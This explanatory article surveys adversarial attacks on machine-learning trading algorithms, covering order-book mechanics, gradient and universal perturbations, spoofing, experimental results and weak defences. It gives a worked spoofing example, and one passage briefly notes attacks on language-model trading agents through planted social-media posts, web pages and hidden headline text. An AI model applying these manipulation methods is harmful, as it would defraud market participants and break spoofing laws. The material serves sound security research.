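# Adversarial attacks on trading algorithms: do they carry over from simulated to real markets?

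## What is an adversarial attack on a trading algorithm?

A trading algorithm is a computer program that decides what to buy and sell on a financial market and sends the orders. Many of these programs use a machine-learning model, trained on past market data, to predict whether a price is about to rise or fall. An adversarial attack is an attempt to make such a program predict wrongly, and so trade badly, by altering the information it receives. Much of the early research on adversarial attacks concerned image classifiers, where the attacker can change pixels at will. Market information consists largely of other people's orders, so an attacker must usually send orders to change it. These orders cost money, may turn into unwanted trades, and provoke reactions from other traders. How dangerous the attacks are depends on whether they still work under those conditions.

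### The limit order book

Gould, Porter and colleagues (2010), in *Limit order books*, reported that more than half of the world's financial markets match buyers with sellers through a limit order book, the public list of unfilled orders for an asset. A limit order sets a quantity and the worst price the trader will accept. If nobody will meet that price, the order stays in the book until somebody does or the trader cancels it. A market order trades immediately against the waiting orders. The bid is the highest price among the waiting buy orders, and the ask is the lowest among the waiting sell orders. The spread is the gap between the bid and the ask, and the mid-price is the point halfway between them. Most exchanges fill the best-priced orders first and, when prices are equal, the oldest first.

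The table shows the order book for an invented share, with three price levels on each side. It gives the book at the start and after each of two alternative events.

| | At the start | After somebody buys 300 shares | After somebody instead adds a buy order for 400 shares at $10.00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell orders at $10.03 | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| Sell orders at $10.02 | 400 | 300 | 400 |
| Sell orders at $10.01 | 200 | 0 | 200 |
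| Buy orders at $10.00 | 300 | 300 | 700 |
| Buy orders at $9.99 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Buy orders at $9.98 | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Imbalance, best prices only | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.56 |
| Imbalance, all levels | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

An order arrives to buy 300 shares at up to $10.02. The exchange matches it with the 200 shares on sale at $10.01 and then with 100 of those at $10.02. The buyer pays the price of each waiting order, for a total of $3,004. The ask is now $10.02, and the mid-price has risen from $10.005 to $10.01. That half-cent rise is the buyer's market impact, the price change that a trader's own orders cause. Part of it may fade as new sell orders arrive, and part may stay.

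Order-book imbalance is the difference between displayed buy and sell quantity, often divided by their sum so that it runs from −1 (only sellers) to 1 (only buyers). At the start, the best prices show 300 shares to buy and 200 to sell, which gives an imbalance of 100/500, or 0.20. The purchase lowers the imbalance at the best prices to zero but raises the imbalance for the whole book to 0.14. Anyone who wants to influence a program through the imbalance therefore needs to know how many price levels the program counts.

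In the last column, a buy order for 400 shares at $10.00 raises the whole-book imbalance to the same 0.14 without a trade. The order costs nothing until someone sells to its owner, and sellers would first have to fill the 300 older shares queued at the same price, unless their owners cancel. But a burst of selling heavy enough to reach the order would leave its owner with up to 400 shares when the price is probably falling.

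Programs have good reason to watch the imbalance, because it helps predict the next price move. *Queue Imbalance as a One-Tick-Ahead Price Predictor in a Limit Order Book* (Gould and Bonart, 2015) tested the best-price version on ten heavily traded Nasdaq stocks over the whole of 2014. For each stock, the study fitted a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of inputs into a probability, to predict the direction of the next mid-price move. On data held back from the fitting, the regressions classified moves better than a model that assumed no relationship, by about 50–60% for stocks under $50 and 10–30% for stocks over $100. The signal is hard to profit from because the move it predicts is usually smaller than the spread, as *Trade arrival dynamics and quote imbalance in a limit order book* (2013) showed, but it still helps in choosing when to place or withdraw an order. *The Market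 Maker's Dilemma* (2025), a study of traders who make money by quoting both buy and sell prices, counts a book as favourable to a buy order when the imbalance exceeds 0.5. The 400-share order in the table raises the imbalance above that threshold.

### What a stranger's orders can reach

*Taking Over the Stock Market* (Nehemya, Mathov and colleagues, 2020) divides a typical trading algorithm into three steps. The program prepares market data, passes them to a prediction model (which traders call the alpha model), and uses execution rules to turn the prediction into orders. People still write most of those rules by hand, so the prediction model is the natural target for an attack. The program also trades within risk limits, such as a cap on holdings or a stop-loss that halts trading once losses pass a set amount.

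An attacker's orders enter a trading algorithm's input data directly, but papers differ on how much control this gives. *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading* (Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2021) describes direct control over the input signal, because the exchange sends the same data to everyone and new orders appear in it almost immediately. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) says that the attacker's orders will appear in the victim's data feed, but that the attacker cannot change what the victim observes of a third party's orders. The second description is more accurate, because an attacker can easily add quantity to the order book but can remove someone else's only by trading with them at their price.

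The other parts are harder for an attacker to influence. Orders affect the prediction only through the data, unless the victim's firm retrains its model on recent market records. If it does, the attacker's orders become training data, and the US standards agency NIST (2025) would class the attack as poisoning. An outsider cannot change the execution rules, but can change their results by trading against the victim's waiting orders or by buying shares before the victim can. An outsider cannot move a stop-loss either, but could in principle push the price far enough to trigger it, though doing so would probably be expensive.

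### Adversarial samples

An adversarial sample is an input that someone has altered slightly and deliberately so that a model gets it wrong. The best-known recipe for making one is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced for images:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original input, a list of numbers, and y is the correct answer. J is the loss, which measures how wrong the model's output is, and θ stands for the model's internal settings. The gradient, ∇ₓ J, gives how fast the loss changes as each input number increases. The sign function keeps only whether each of these rates is positive or negative. So the method moves every input number up or down by the same small amount, ε, in whichever direction increases the loss.

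Such small nudges matter because they add up. Suppose a logistic regression has 80 inputs, enough for a price and a quantity at twenty levels on each side of a book, with every weight of magnitude 0.1 and ε set to 0.5. One nudge shifts the model's score by only 0.05. Eighty nudges, each in the harmful direction, shift it by 4, enough to turn an 88% probability of a price rise into 12%. If the directions are random, the nudges mostly cancel, and the typical shift is about 0.45. A model that tolerates noisy data, as every market model must, may therefore still be open to attack.

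For logistic regression, the method finds the most damaging change possible within the limit ε. For neural networks, it approximates that change, which works because the networks behave nearly linearly over short distances. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate. Attacks with ε set to a quarter of the range from black to white raised the error rate to 99%.

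The recipe assumes that the attacker can change every number independently and in either direction. This is true of images but not of an order book, where quantities are whole numbers, prices move in fixed steps, and the bid must stay below the ask. The gradient may well point toward fewer sell orders at a level where they all belong to other people, and the attacker cannot cancel those. NIST describes the same problem in computer security, where methods borrowed from images produced altered network traffic or programs that could not exist.

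### What the attacker knows

The gradient depends on the model's settings, which trading firms keep secret. NIST sorts attacks by the attacker's knowledge. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data and design. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system but may be able to submit inputs and see the outputs. Gray-box attacks cover the range in between. The white-box assumption is seldom realistic and is mainly used to find out how bad the worst case could be.

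The raw input to a trading algorithm is more or less public, since attacker and victim can buy the same feed, but what the victim computes from the feed is private. The models that Goldblum and colleagues attacked take in the average price of all displayed orders, weighted by quantity. In the example above, the 400-share buy order raises the imbalance but lowers that average from $10.0063 to $10.0054, because the order's price is below the old average. One order could thus push two victims in opposite directions if one uses the imbalance and the other uses the average.

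When the victim model is secret, the attacker usually trains a surrogate model that they can inspect freely. The attacker crafts adversarial samples against the surrogate and tries them on the victim. Model transfer occurs when an attack built on one model also fools another. In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) needed only 800 queries to each of two commercial classifiers to make Amazon's misclassify 96% of their adversarial samples and Google's 89%.

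No exchange lets an attacker query the victim's model. The order book is anonymous, so the attacker may not even know which orders are the victim's, let alone what its model predicted. The attacker can still train a surrogate model on public data to predict the next price move and hope that the victim's model has learned much the same thing. According to *Adversarial trading* (Miot, 2021), this requires that the attacker can influence the surrogate's inputs and that the surrogate predicts something that matters to the traders under attack.

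Timing is another obstacle, because computing the best change to a minute of market data requires the whole minute, and by then the victim has acted. An attacker can avoid this problem with a universal perturbation, a single precomputed change that fools a model on many inputs, including future ones. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, defined it as a change v, no larger than a set limit, that alters the model's answer on at least a chosen share of all inputs. Their algorithm goes through a collection of examples. Whenever the current v fails to fool the model on one of them, the algorithm adds the smallest extra change that does, then shrinks the total back to the limit if necessary. On new images, the perturbations fooled the network they were made for 78–94% of the time and other networks 39–74% of the time. This drop gives a fair picture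 of how much less effective an attack becomes when transferred to another model, at least for images.

### From sample to agent

An attack also requires someone to create the misleading input. Miot distinguished finding adversarial samples from finding agents that can "implement" them, and noted that little research had gone into the agents. An adversarial agent is a trader whose own actions create inputs that mislead another trader's model.

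An attacker finds an adversarial sample by solving for one small change that flips one prediction. To find an adversarial agent, the attacker has to choose a rule that specifies which orders to send and cancel next for every state of the order book and of the agent's own holdings. Each order changes the book that the agent and everyone else will face a moment later. The agent is limited by the money it can put at risk rather than by the size of the change. A sample succeeds when the prediction flips, but an agent needs the victim to act on the false prediction and, if it trades for profit, needs to earn more from that action than its own orders lose. A victim may be highly vulnerable to adversarial samples even though no agent can produce them without losing too much money. An agent might also do harm without looking for samples, by learning through trial and error which of its actions are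 followed by the victim's mistakes.

Whether the attacker needs an agent depends on the route to the victim. One route is the victim's data feed. Nehemya and colleagues consider an intruder who intercepts the data between broker and trader, a dishonest broker, and someone who has broken into an honest broker's systems. Each can add the perturbation to the numbers directly, so a sample is enough, but the attacker must commit a computer crime or already be the broker. A second route is the order book, which is open to anyone with a trading account, but there the attacker needs an agent. Some trading systems now run on language models, so the text they read is a third route. In *Contagion on the Trading Floor*, Sua, Dong and colleagues (2026) attack such systems through social-media posts alone, and *Poisoning Agentic Alpha* (2026) includes an attacker who plants content on web pages that the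 trading programs consult. Neither attack requires the attacker to access the victim's system or place an order.

Attacks through the order book have a long history under the name of spoofing, which means placing orders one intends to cancel, to give a false picture of supply or demand. Suppose the 400 shares on sale at $10.02 in the example belong to a spoofer, who could get only $10.00 by selling at once. The spoofer adds the buy order for 400 shares at $10.00. Other traders, or their programs, take the longer queue of buyers as a sign that the price will rise, and one of them buys 300 shares, the last 100 from the spoofer at $10.02. The spoofer then cancels the buy order. The spoofer gains two cents a share, or two dollars in total, so spoofing is worthwhile only with large orders or many repetitions.

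Goldblum and colleagues call spoofing orders "naive hand-crafted adversarial perturbations". The description fits because a person guesses which change to the order book will mislead others, whereas an algorithm would compute it. They add that the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 made spoofing illegal in the United States. However, spoofing requires an intention to cancel the orders. An adversarial agent might mislead its victim with orders it would allow to be filled, which would not be spoofing but might break other rules.

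### Simulated markets

Testing such an agent on a live exchange would be expensive and possibly illegal, so researchers use substitutes such as simulators and recorded market data. This introduces a second kind of transfer, market transfer, which means that an attack developed in a simulator also works in a real market. Market transfer is independent of model transfer. An attack may carry over from a surrogate to five other models tested on the same recorded data and still fail on an exchange because other traders respond to it. An attacker who had stolen the victim's exact model would not need model transfer, but still would not know whether orders that worked in simulation would work in a real market.

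A replay test runs on recorded market data. The simulator in *Asynchronous Deep Double Duelling Q-Learning for Trading-Signal Execution* (2023), for example, rebuilds the Nasdaq order book from the historical stream of new, changed and cancelled orders. Goldblum and colleagues insert the attacker's orders into recorded books and count them as filled once a trade takes place at their price. The recorded prices and quantities are real, but the recorded traders don't react to the attacker. Some tests don't use orders at all. *TraderBench* (2026) alters historical cryptocurrency prices to plant false signals for common strategies. This measures how easily a program is misled, but not whether any trader could produce those prices.

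An agent-based simulator is an artificial market in which programmed traders react to each other through a working order book. ABIDES is the open-source simulator that researchers use most, and Miot built a small one for his experiment. An attack in such a simulator can set off a chain of responses, as it might on an exchange. But the responses are only as realistic as the traders' programming, and a trader programmed to follow the order book's imbalance blindly will be easy to fool.

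Generative simulators produce artificial prices or orders from a model fitted to real data. The model may be a neural network or a statistical model, as in *A Deterministic Limit Order Book Simulator with Hawkes-Driven Order Flow* (2025), where each new order briefly raises the chance of further ones. Gould and Bonart criticize older models of random order flow for leaving out real traders' strategies and so missing much of the feedback between orders. A neural network that takes the current order book as its input can do better, because an attacker's orders will change what it generates. But it learned those reactions from ordinary trading, so its response to an attack unlike anything in its data is unreliable.

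## Can small changes to market data fool a price-prediction model?

Small changes do fool price-prediction models on recorded data. Goldblum and colleagues showed this by adding orders to recorded order books, and Nehemya and colleagues showed it by altering the prices a program receives. What the results mean for a trading firm depends on how well the models predicted before the attack and on what the attacker could change.

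### Adding orders to a recorded book

Goldblum and colleagues used Nasdaq order books for Ford, General Electric and Nvidia from September and October 2019. They took a snapshot every hundredth of a second during the first hour of trading, the busiest of the day. For each stock, they trained on 16 days of data and tested on the next four. Each snapshot holds the ten best buy and ten best sell prices with their quantities, which the researchers reduced to one number, the quantity-weighted average price. The model takes one minute of these averages (6,000 numbers) and predicts whether the price ten seconds later will have risen, fallen or stayed within a narrow band. The three outcomes are about equally common, so a random guess is right 33.3% of the time.

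The researchers built three models for each stock: a linear classifier, which adds up weighted inputs; a feed-forward network, which passes the input through successive layers of simple units; and an LSTM, a network that reads a sequence step by step and keeps a memory of it.

The attacker may add whole shares at any of the 20 prices and at any moment in the minute. An added order has to appear in later snapshots too, so the attack program copies it forward at its dollar price until a recorded trade fills it. The program also has to track the order's rank, because the best price keeps moving and an order at the third-best price in one snapshot may be at the fifth-best in the next. Goldblum and colleagues wrote this bookkeeping so that the program can compute gradients through it. The gradients show how adding a share at a given price and moment would change the model's error through every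 later snapshot that includes it. The program adjusts the orders step by step to increase the error and rounds them to whole shares. It stops when the prediction is wrong or when filling all the orders would cost more than $100,000.

For comparison, the researchers also inserted random orders worth more than $2 million per attempt. The table gives the changes in accuracy in percentage points.

| Stock and model | Accuracy on clean data | Change with random orders | Change with computed orders | Average value of computed orders in successful attacks |
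|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford, linear | 34.7% | −0.3 | −18.0 | $26,808 |
| Ford, feed-forward | 36.6% | −3.4 | −29.3 | $24,055 |
| Ford, LSTM | 36.4% | −0.9 | −14.6 | $10,340 |
| General Electric, linear | 36.4% | −1.4 | −16.9 | $34,513 |
| General Electric, feed-forward | 36.9% | −3.2 | −27.0 | $23,853 |
| General Electric, LSTM | 35.7% | −2.6 | −15.1 | $12,580 |
| Nvidia, linear | 34.2% | +3.3 | −5.2 | $53,805 |
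| Nvidia, feed-forward | 35.7% | −1.3 | −8.1 | $49,556 |
| Nvidia, LSTM | 37.1% | −1.2 | −1.6 | $5,327 |

The attack had its largest effect on the feed-forward network for Ford stock, cutting its accuracy from 36.6% to 7.2%. The attacker's orders made up about 0.4% of the shares in the order book. They cost the attacker less than a dollar on average, before fees, because few of them filled within the minute and prices rose about as often as they fell. That cost figure comes from recorded data, in which nobody reacts to the new orders.

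The attack barely worked on Nvidia. At the time, an Nvidia share cost about $180 and a Ford share about $9, and Nvidia traded about a fifth of Ford's volume. The attack program calculates orders in fractions of a share, then rounds them to whole shares. When shares are expensive and the order book holds few of them, a difference of one share matters more, so the rounded orders no longer have the calculated effect. Goldblum and colleagues infer that predictions for such stocks are more robust in general, at least for models that use the weighted average. But the algorithm may be partly responsible, since a search that used whole shares from the start might find attacks that this one misses because of rounding.

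Nehemya and colleagues object that the method suits only stocks with low trading volume, because in a busy market the order book may have changed completely by the time the attacker's orders arrive. Together, the two arguments limit the attacker to a narrow range of stocks whose order books are deep enough for fine adjustments but change slowly enough for the orders to arrive in time.

### What a barely predictive model can lose

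The attack cut the model's accuracy from 36.6% to 7.2%, but the model was only three points better than guessing to begin with, so the drop doesn't show that the attack broke an accurate model. The weak starting point is realistic, since Goldblum and colleagues note that profitable models typically beat simple baselines by only a few points.

The attacker in this experiment knows the future price and pushes the model's prediction away from the correct answer. Such an attacker could cut even a no-skill model's accuracy from 33% to nearly zero. The fall in accuracy therefore measures how easily the model's output moves, and a real attacker could not reproduce it. Without knowing the future price, an attacker can at most force a chosen answer, such as "up", and the victim will still be right whenever the price happens to rise. The victim loses its small forecasting advantage, and its orders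 become predictable. Any gain for the attacker then depends on trading against those orders.

Small changes in a weak model's scores can also change its prediction. A model that is right 37% of the time, with accurate probabilities, typically gives its top answer a probability of about 37% and each of the other two about 31.5%. A shift of 0.16 in the underlying scores is enough to change the answer. For a classifier that gives one of two answers a probability of 99%, the shift must be 4.6, almost 30 times as large. Many of the flipped predictions were probably too uncertain for a cautious trading program to act on anyway.

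The comparison with random orders has a similar flaw, because the models' accuracy is too close to chance to be a good measure of sensitivity. If random orders scrambled every prediction, accuracy would fall only to 33.3%, since a scrambled answer is still right a third of the time. Accuracy for Ford's feed-forward network fell to 33.1%, which wiped out its advantage over guessing, although Goldblum and colleagues conclude that their models are robust to noise. On Nvidia, random orders raised the linear model's accuracy to 37.5%, higher than any model in the study achieved on clean data. The computed orders are still far more efficient, using roughly an eightieth of the money against Ford's feed-forward network.

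*Deep limit order book forecasting* (2025) found that high forecasting power does not necessarily yield tradable signals, so better accuracy would not settle the question either. The paper proposed judging models by how likely they are to forecast a complete transaction correctly. An attack on a model that scores well by that standard would be more informative than any of the results above.

### An attack that does not need the future

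Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge that their basic attack is unrealistic because the attacker needs the correct answer, the whole minute of data and the victim's model. They therefore also computed universal perturbations, which in this setting are fixed schedules of orders. Each schedule is designed to produce a chosen prediction and specifies how many shares to add at each moment and how far from the best price to place them. The researchers counted a success only when the model had correctly classified an input from another class and then switched to the chosen one.

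For Ford stock, a schedule computed from the feed-forward network succeeded on 36% of such inputs against that network, 12% against the linear model and 40% against the LSTM. A schedule computed from the linear model succeeded on 9.5% against that model, 24% against the feed-forward network and 31% against the LSTM. The added orders made up about 1% of the displayed quantity. These rates are much less dramatic than the earlier falls in accuracy, but they are better evidence of a threat because the attacker doesn't know the future or, in the transferred cases, the target model's settings.

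The LSTM lost the least accuracy when attacked directly on Ford data, but the transferred schedules fooled it most often. Goldblum and colleagues suspect gradient masking, in which an attacker learns little from the model's gradient even though small changes to the input could still fool the model. A firm that tested its LSTM only with direct attacks would have overestimated its safety.

The schedules also make sense to a human. To make the model predict a fall, the attacker places sell orders, then buy orders, then more sell orders. This produces a temporary peak or trough in the weighted average, and the model predicts a return towards the earlier level. One schedule, computed without a penalty on size, used orders equal to 3.8% of the book and fooled the model on 157 of the 341 inputs it had classified correctly. Adding the penalty cut the orders to 0.9% of the book, and the schedule still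 fooled the model on 123 of them.

### Altering the price feed

Nehemya and colleagues gave the attacker control of the victim's data feed, so this attacker places no orders. They used one-minute prices and volumes for companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US firms, from September 2017 to February 2018. Three neural networks each used 25 minutes of data to predict whether the price would be higher or lower five minutes later. They were right about 66–68% of the time on new data, a far larger edge than the few points Goldblum and colleagues consider typical of profitable models.

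The attack is again a universal perturbation, built from 120 samples from three trading days in early January 2018 and designed to make the models always predict a rise. It changed prices by about 0.02%, or less than four cents for shares costing $141 on average. Across five stocks and six later weeks, the models predicted a rise for more than 92% of the altered inputs on average.

Half of the test samples were real rises, so an unbiased model would already predict a rise about half of the time without any attack. The attack changed roughly 40–44% of predictions. Equally large random changes to the data altered 16–18%, if the paper's untargeted measure counts changed predictions, as its values suggest. The flips from random changes largely cancelled out, so the share of predicted rises moved by at most two percentage points, whereas nearly all the predictions that the attack changed flipped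 in the same direction.

A change of 0.02% is tiny compared with the price, but less so compared with the changes the models use as input. All three models receive the same 17 features, mostly changes in average price, variability and trend over five-minute blocks. A share with an annual volatility of 20% typically moves about 0.14% in five minutes, so the perturbation is roughly a seventh of that move. The attack did worst in the week of 2–8 February 2018, when the market dropped sharply several times. Nehemya and colleagues suggest that a perturbation made from normal data is less able to turn such falls into predicted rises. The perturbation also stayed the same size while the real moves grew, which may also have weakened the attack.

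Perturbations transferred very well between models. For IBM and Apple, those made for one network led the others to predict "rise" 93–95% of the time. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found much weaker transfer between image networks. Nehemya and colleagues attribute their high rates to preprocessing code that the three models shared. The networks had different designs but used the same features and training data. Goldblum and colleagues' models also all received the same weighted average. Neither experiment tested transfer to a target model that processes the market data differently, which an outside attacker would normally face. The results apply more directly to traders who run the same open-source program.

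### From a wrong prediction to a wrong trade

A wrong prediction does harm only if it changes what the program does. In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Algorithmic Trading Policies*, Faghan, Piazza and colleagues (2020) attacked two programs that choose trades directly. Both learned by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward, a method called reinforcement learning. The attacker knows the targeted program's settings and alters its incoming data.

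The simpler attacked model traded one share at a time on one-minute Russian stock prices and could buy, sell or wait. When the attacker tried to alter every decision with the fast gradient sign method, about 66% of 31,779 attempts succeeded. A second method, which searches for the smallest effective change, succeeded 41% of the time. Some of the alterations were not small. One reduced a 0.7% rise within a minute to 0.02%, which almost entirely removed the price move.

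The other target ran in TensorTrade, an open-source framework that people also use for live trading. It had 181 possible actions, covering different order sizes and exit rules. The gradient method failed in 236 of 242 attempts, and the other method failed in 240 of 246. This is partly because the standard was stricter and counted an attack as a failure if it changed only the size of a purchase. The features also had very different scales, so the researchers had to choose by hand how far to alter each one. Even so, the attacks lowered the program's total reward, which suggests that a few changed decisions can matter. Faghan and colleagues also delayed the newest data by one step, an attack that requires no knowledge of the model and no calculation.

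Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2025), in *The Ephemeral Threat*, measured how altered data affects profits. Their program used an LSTM to forecast next-day prices for 38 stocks and earned 25% over a simulated two years. The attacker changes one stock's price on one day, making it look like a transmission error, but cannot see inside the program and so cannot calculate the best day or size for the change. *SAMLAF* (Apruzzese and Rizvani, 2026), a summary of the project, reports that one such change hardly affected the forecast but altered a trade, which altered all the later ones. Final returns were lower than without the attack in over 60% of tests.

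The 60% figure indicates only a modest bias towards harm, because any disturbance that changes a portfolio's path will leave it poorer about half the time by luck alone. The more useful finding is that the size of a forecast error is a poor guide to its financial effect. The same project searched more than 7,000 peer-reviewed papers and another 390 from Google Scholar, and found only five on the security of machine learning in trading systems.

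*Targeted Manipulation* (Luszczynski, 2025) measures how attacks affect a forecast's slope separately from how they affect its error. The target, a network called N-HiTS, uses 100 days of prices to forecast the next 20. With price changes of up to 2%, a hundred times the size used by Nehemya and colleagues, a standard attack raised the average error from 2.15 to 3.38 but barely changed the forecast's slope. An attack designed to steepen the forecast doubled its slope while raising the error only to 2.26. A buyer cares about the slope, so a firm that monitored average error would notice the less harmful attack first. The attacker needs the model's gradients, which Luszczynski proposes to obtain by planting malware in the software that runs the model.

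### Defences

A firm could try to filter out altered data. Nehemya and colleagues gave two detectors an unrealistic advantage by training them on the same perturbation used to test them. One compared each input with its nearest known examples and failed to find the altered data. The other, a neural network, found more of it but raised many false alarms, and both got worse over the following weeks. Luszczynski's detector was right only 52–56% of the time on the slope attacks, when random guessing would be right 50% of the time. It reached 93% when a second neural network generated the fake prices, because that network kept producing nearly the same shape.

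Retraining the attacked model on altered data with the correct labels was no better as a defence. When altered samples made up 40% of the retraining data, the share of attacked inputs that the model labelled "rise" fell from over 90% to about 70%, but its accuracy on clean data also fell, from almost 70% to just under 60%. Nehemya and colleagues conclude that this defence does not suit trading, probably because the real signal is nearly as small as the perturbation, so a model that learns to ignore the perturbation also ignores part of the signal.

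The conclusion may not hold for every financial model. *Distributional Adversarial Attacks and Training in Deep Hedging* (He, Sutter and Gonon, 2025) studied neural networks that choose trades to offset the risk of other holdings. Small shifts in the input data made ordinary networks perform much worse, but networks trained against such shifts did better on new data. A hedging program mainly has to limit losses in many possible markets and doesn't depend on a faint signal of prices over the next five minutes. *Evaluating and defending against adversarial attacks on LLM-generated LSTM Models* (2026) tested LSTM models whose code a language model had written, and found that defences reduced the damage but left vulnerabilities.

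Nehemya and colleagues also suggest buying data from several brokers and discarding anything that doesn't match. This costs money, and even untampered feeds differ slightly in timing, but it should catch an attacker who controls only one feed. It would not catch an attacker who places orders on the exchange, because every broker would report those orders correctly.

### Should every model be vulnerable?

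The experiments cover a handful of models, but Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) proved in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* that, under certain conditions, small changes can alter any classifier's answer.

They assume that each input comes from a hidden list of d random numbers, each drawn independently from a bell curve. A generator turns this list into the data. The generator must be smooth, so that a small change in the hidden numbers produces only a small change in the data. In the simplest version, moving the hidden list by some distance moves the data by at most L times that distance. Let r be the smallest change to an input that alters the classifier's answer while still producing data that the generator could have made. If no class accounts for more than half of the data, then for any distance η:

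P(r ≤ η) ≥ 1 − √(π/2) · e^(−(η/L)²/2)

Setting η to 2L gives a probability of at least 83%. After rescaling, an input's typical size is about √d, so with L = 1 and d = 100 hidden numbers, a change of one-fifth of the input's size is enough for most inputs. With 10,000 hidden numbers, one-fiftieth is enough.

The proof uses a geometric fact about bell curves in many dimensions. If a region contains half of the probability, then that region and all points within a distance of 2 of it contain at least 97.7%. So if a classifier divides the hidden space into two equal halves, at least 95% of points lie within 2 of the other half, whatever the boundary's shape. Random noise rarely crosses the boundary, because in 100 dimensions a random step of length 2 typically moves only about 0.2 in any particular direction.

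A further theorem covers transfer between models: if two classifiers disagree on at most a share δ of inputs, the guarantee for a single change that alters both answers is lower by 2δ. With 10% disagreement, the 83% becomes 63%. Highly accurate classifiers must agree on most inputs, but two market models that are right 37% of the time could disagree on many. They may still agree because they have learned the same weak pattern, but their accuracy does not ensure it. The theorem also shows only that a shared change exists, not how an attacker could find it without the victim's model.

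In tests on photographs of house numbers, the bound implied that a change of 36% of an image's size would be enough to fool the network on a quarter of images. In practice, changes of about 3% were enough, even when the altered image had to be one the generator could produce. The bound is therefore only a loose upper limit on robustness.

Market data fit the assumptions poorly. Large price moves are much more common than a bell curve allows, and a generator with a fixed L cannot produce such heavy tails from bell-curve inputs. *Limitations of Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2018) extended the result to a wider family of distributions, including log-concave ones, whose tails shrink at least exponentially, but heavy-tailed price changes fall outside that family too. Order books also jump in whole shares and price steps. Fawzi and colleagues allow some jumps, but then the bound gives no information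 about changes smaller than a jump. A minute of snapshots contains 6,000 numbers, but neighbouring ones are nearly identical, so there may be far fewer independent hidden factors.

*Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) reviews another line of theory, which derives adversarial samples from ordinary mistakes. When data have many dimensions and are concentrated in the right way, even a modest error rate puts most inputs close to one that the classifier gets wrong. A model that is wrong 63% of the time easily meets the error condition, but the theory can't be assumed to apply to markets, because market data may not be concentrated in that way.

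Even if a market met all of the theorem's conditions, the experiments would still be better evidence than the theorem, for two reasons. First, the theorem covers any change in the classifier's answer, whether or not the new answer is worse. Any model that separates "up" from "no change" must switch between them somewhere, and a small change in the data near that boundary may justify the switch. Second, the theorem measures how far the data moves, not how many dollars an attacker would have to spend on trades to move it.

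### Newer order-book models

Many models now receive the individual prices and quantities in the book instead of the single average used in the tests by Goldblum and colleagues. They point out that the average limits the attacker, because added shares can never move it beyond the highest or lowest of the 20 prices. A model that reads every level gives an attacker more numbers to influence. Wu, Mahfouz and colleagues (2021) found problems with the usual way of presenting the book to such models and proposed more robust alternatives. One weakness arises when the input lists prices by rank. A buy order for a single share at an empty price between the bid and the ask becomes the new best bid and pushes every other buy order down one place. The weighted average would barely move, but every number on the buy side of the list could change.

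In *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2025), Fabre and Challet trained a price predictor on cryptocurrency order books, using the size of new orders and their distance from the best price. They aimed to detect spoofing, but such a model could also help an attacker estimate which orders would move predictions most. Other researchers have attacked the artificial markets instead of the predictors. The review *Limit Order Book Simulations* (2024) describes adversarial attacks on a neural network that generates order-book data.

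Much of the newer attack research no longer deals with the order book. Besides the work on daily prices, *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) reports that small numerical changes can mislead trading schemes built on language models, and Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026), in *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, study hidden text in news headlines. The survey *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026) does describe attacks on order-book forecasts, but it relies on work from 2021 and repeats the finding that expensive, thinly traded shares are harder to attack. These studies widen the range of programs known to be vulnerable, but they do not show how a current order-book model would respond to computed orders.

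The closest recent work on defenses is *StochLOB* (2026), a predictor trained on order books with added random shocks, including occasional very large ones. In one of its comparisons, a simple logistic regression predicted 58% of price movements correctly, while DeepLOB, a well-known neural network for order books, predicted only 53%, so newer designs are not always stronger predictors. The designers acknowledge that their shocks are equally likely in every direction once rescaled, while real stress in an order book affects several price levels together and follows a few particular directions. Training on large random shocks therefore does not ensure that the model has seen the harmful combinations of changes. A computed attack searches for those combinations, so robustness to random shocks is weak evidence of how the model would perform against one.

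## What does it take to turn a fooling input into real orders?

An attacker who has calculated a misleading input must still find orders that would produce it, and there may be none. Security researchers have met the same problem when attacking malware detectors. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the feature space, the list of numbers a model receives, from the problem space, the real objects those numbers describe. An attacker can calculate which features would make a malware detector accept an Android app, but must then build a working app that has them. Usually no formula converts the numbers back into an app, and editing the app to change one feature alters others as well.

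In trading, the real objects are orders, and a single order can change many features. Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas, in *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, cite a survey by the Dutch financial regulator in which trading algorithms used between 100 and 1,000 features, and order-book imbalance was one of the most important. An attacker who adds buy orders to raise the imbalance may also change other features the victim uses, such as the number of recent orders and the average order size.

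Attackers can sometimes turn a fooling input into something that works in practice. Pierazzi and colleagues automatically generated thousands of working apps that evaded a leading detector, taking minutes per app on average. But an order book, unlike an app, keeps changing while the attacker tries to alter it, and the attacker's orders cost money, whereas editing an app costs almost nothing.

### What limits the attacker's orders

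A trader who wants to create a particular input cannot remove other people's orders or know the future. The trader also needs capital, acts with a delay, provokes reactions and may end up trading.

An attacker who can add orders but not remove them needs many more shares to create some inputs. Suppose the best prices show 200 shares to buy and 600 to sell, an imbalance of −0.5. If the attacker could delete sell orders, removing 533 shares would bring the imbalance to +0.5. Making the same change by only adding buy orders takes 1,600 shares, three times as many. The attacker could also buy the 533 shares, but would have to pay for and hold them. When Goldblum and colleagues compute their universal schedules of orders, they set every negative quantity to zero, so the schedule omits any reductions the gradient indicates.

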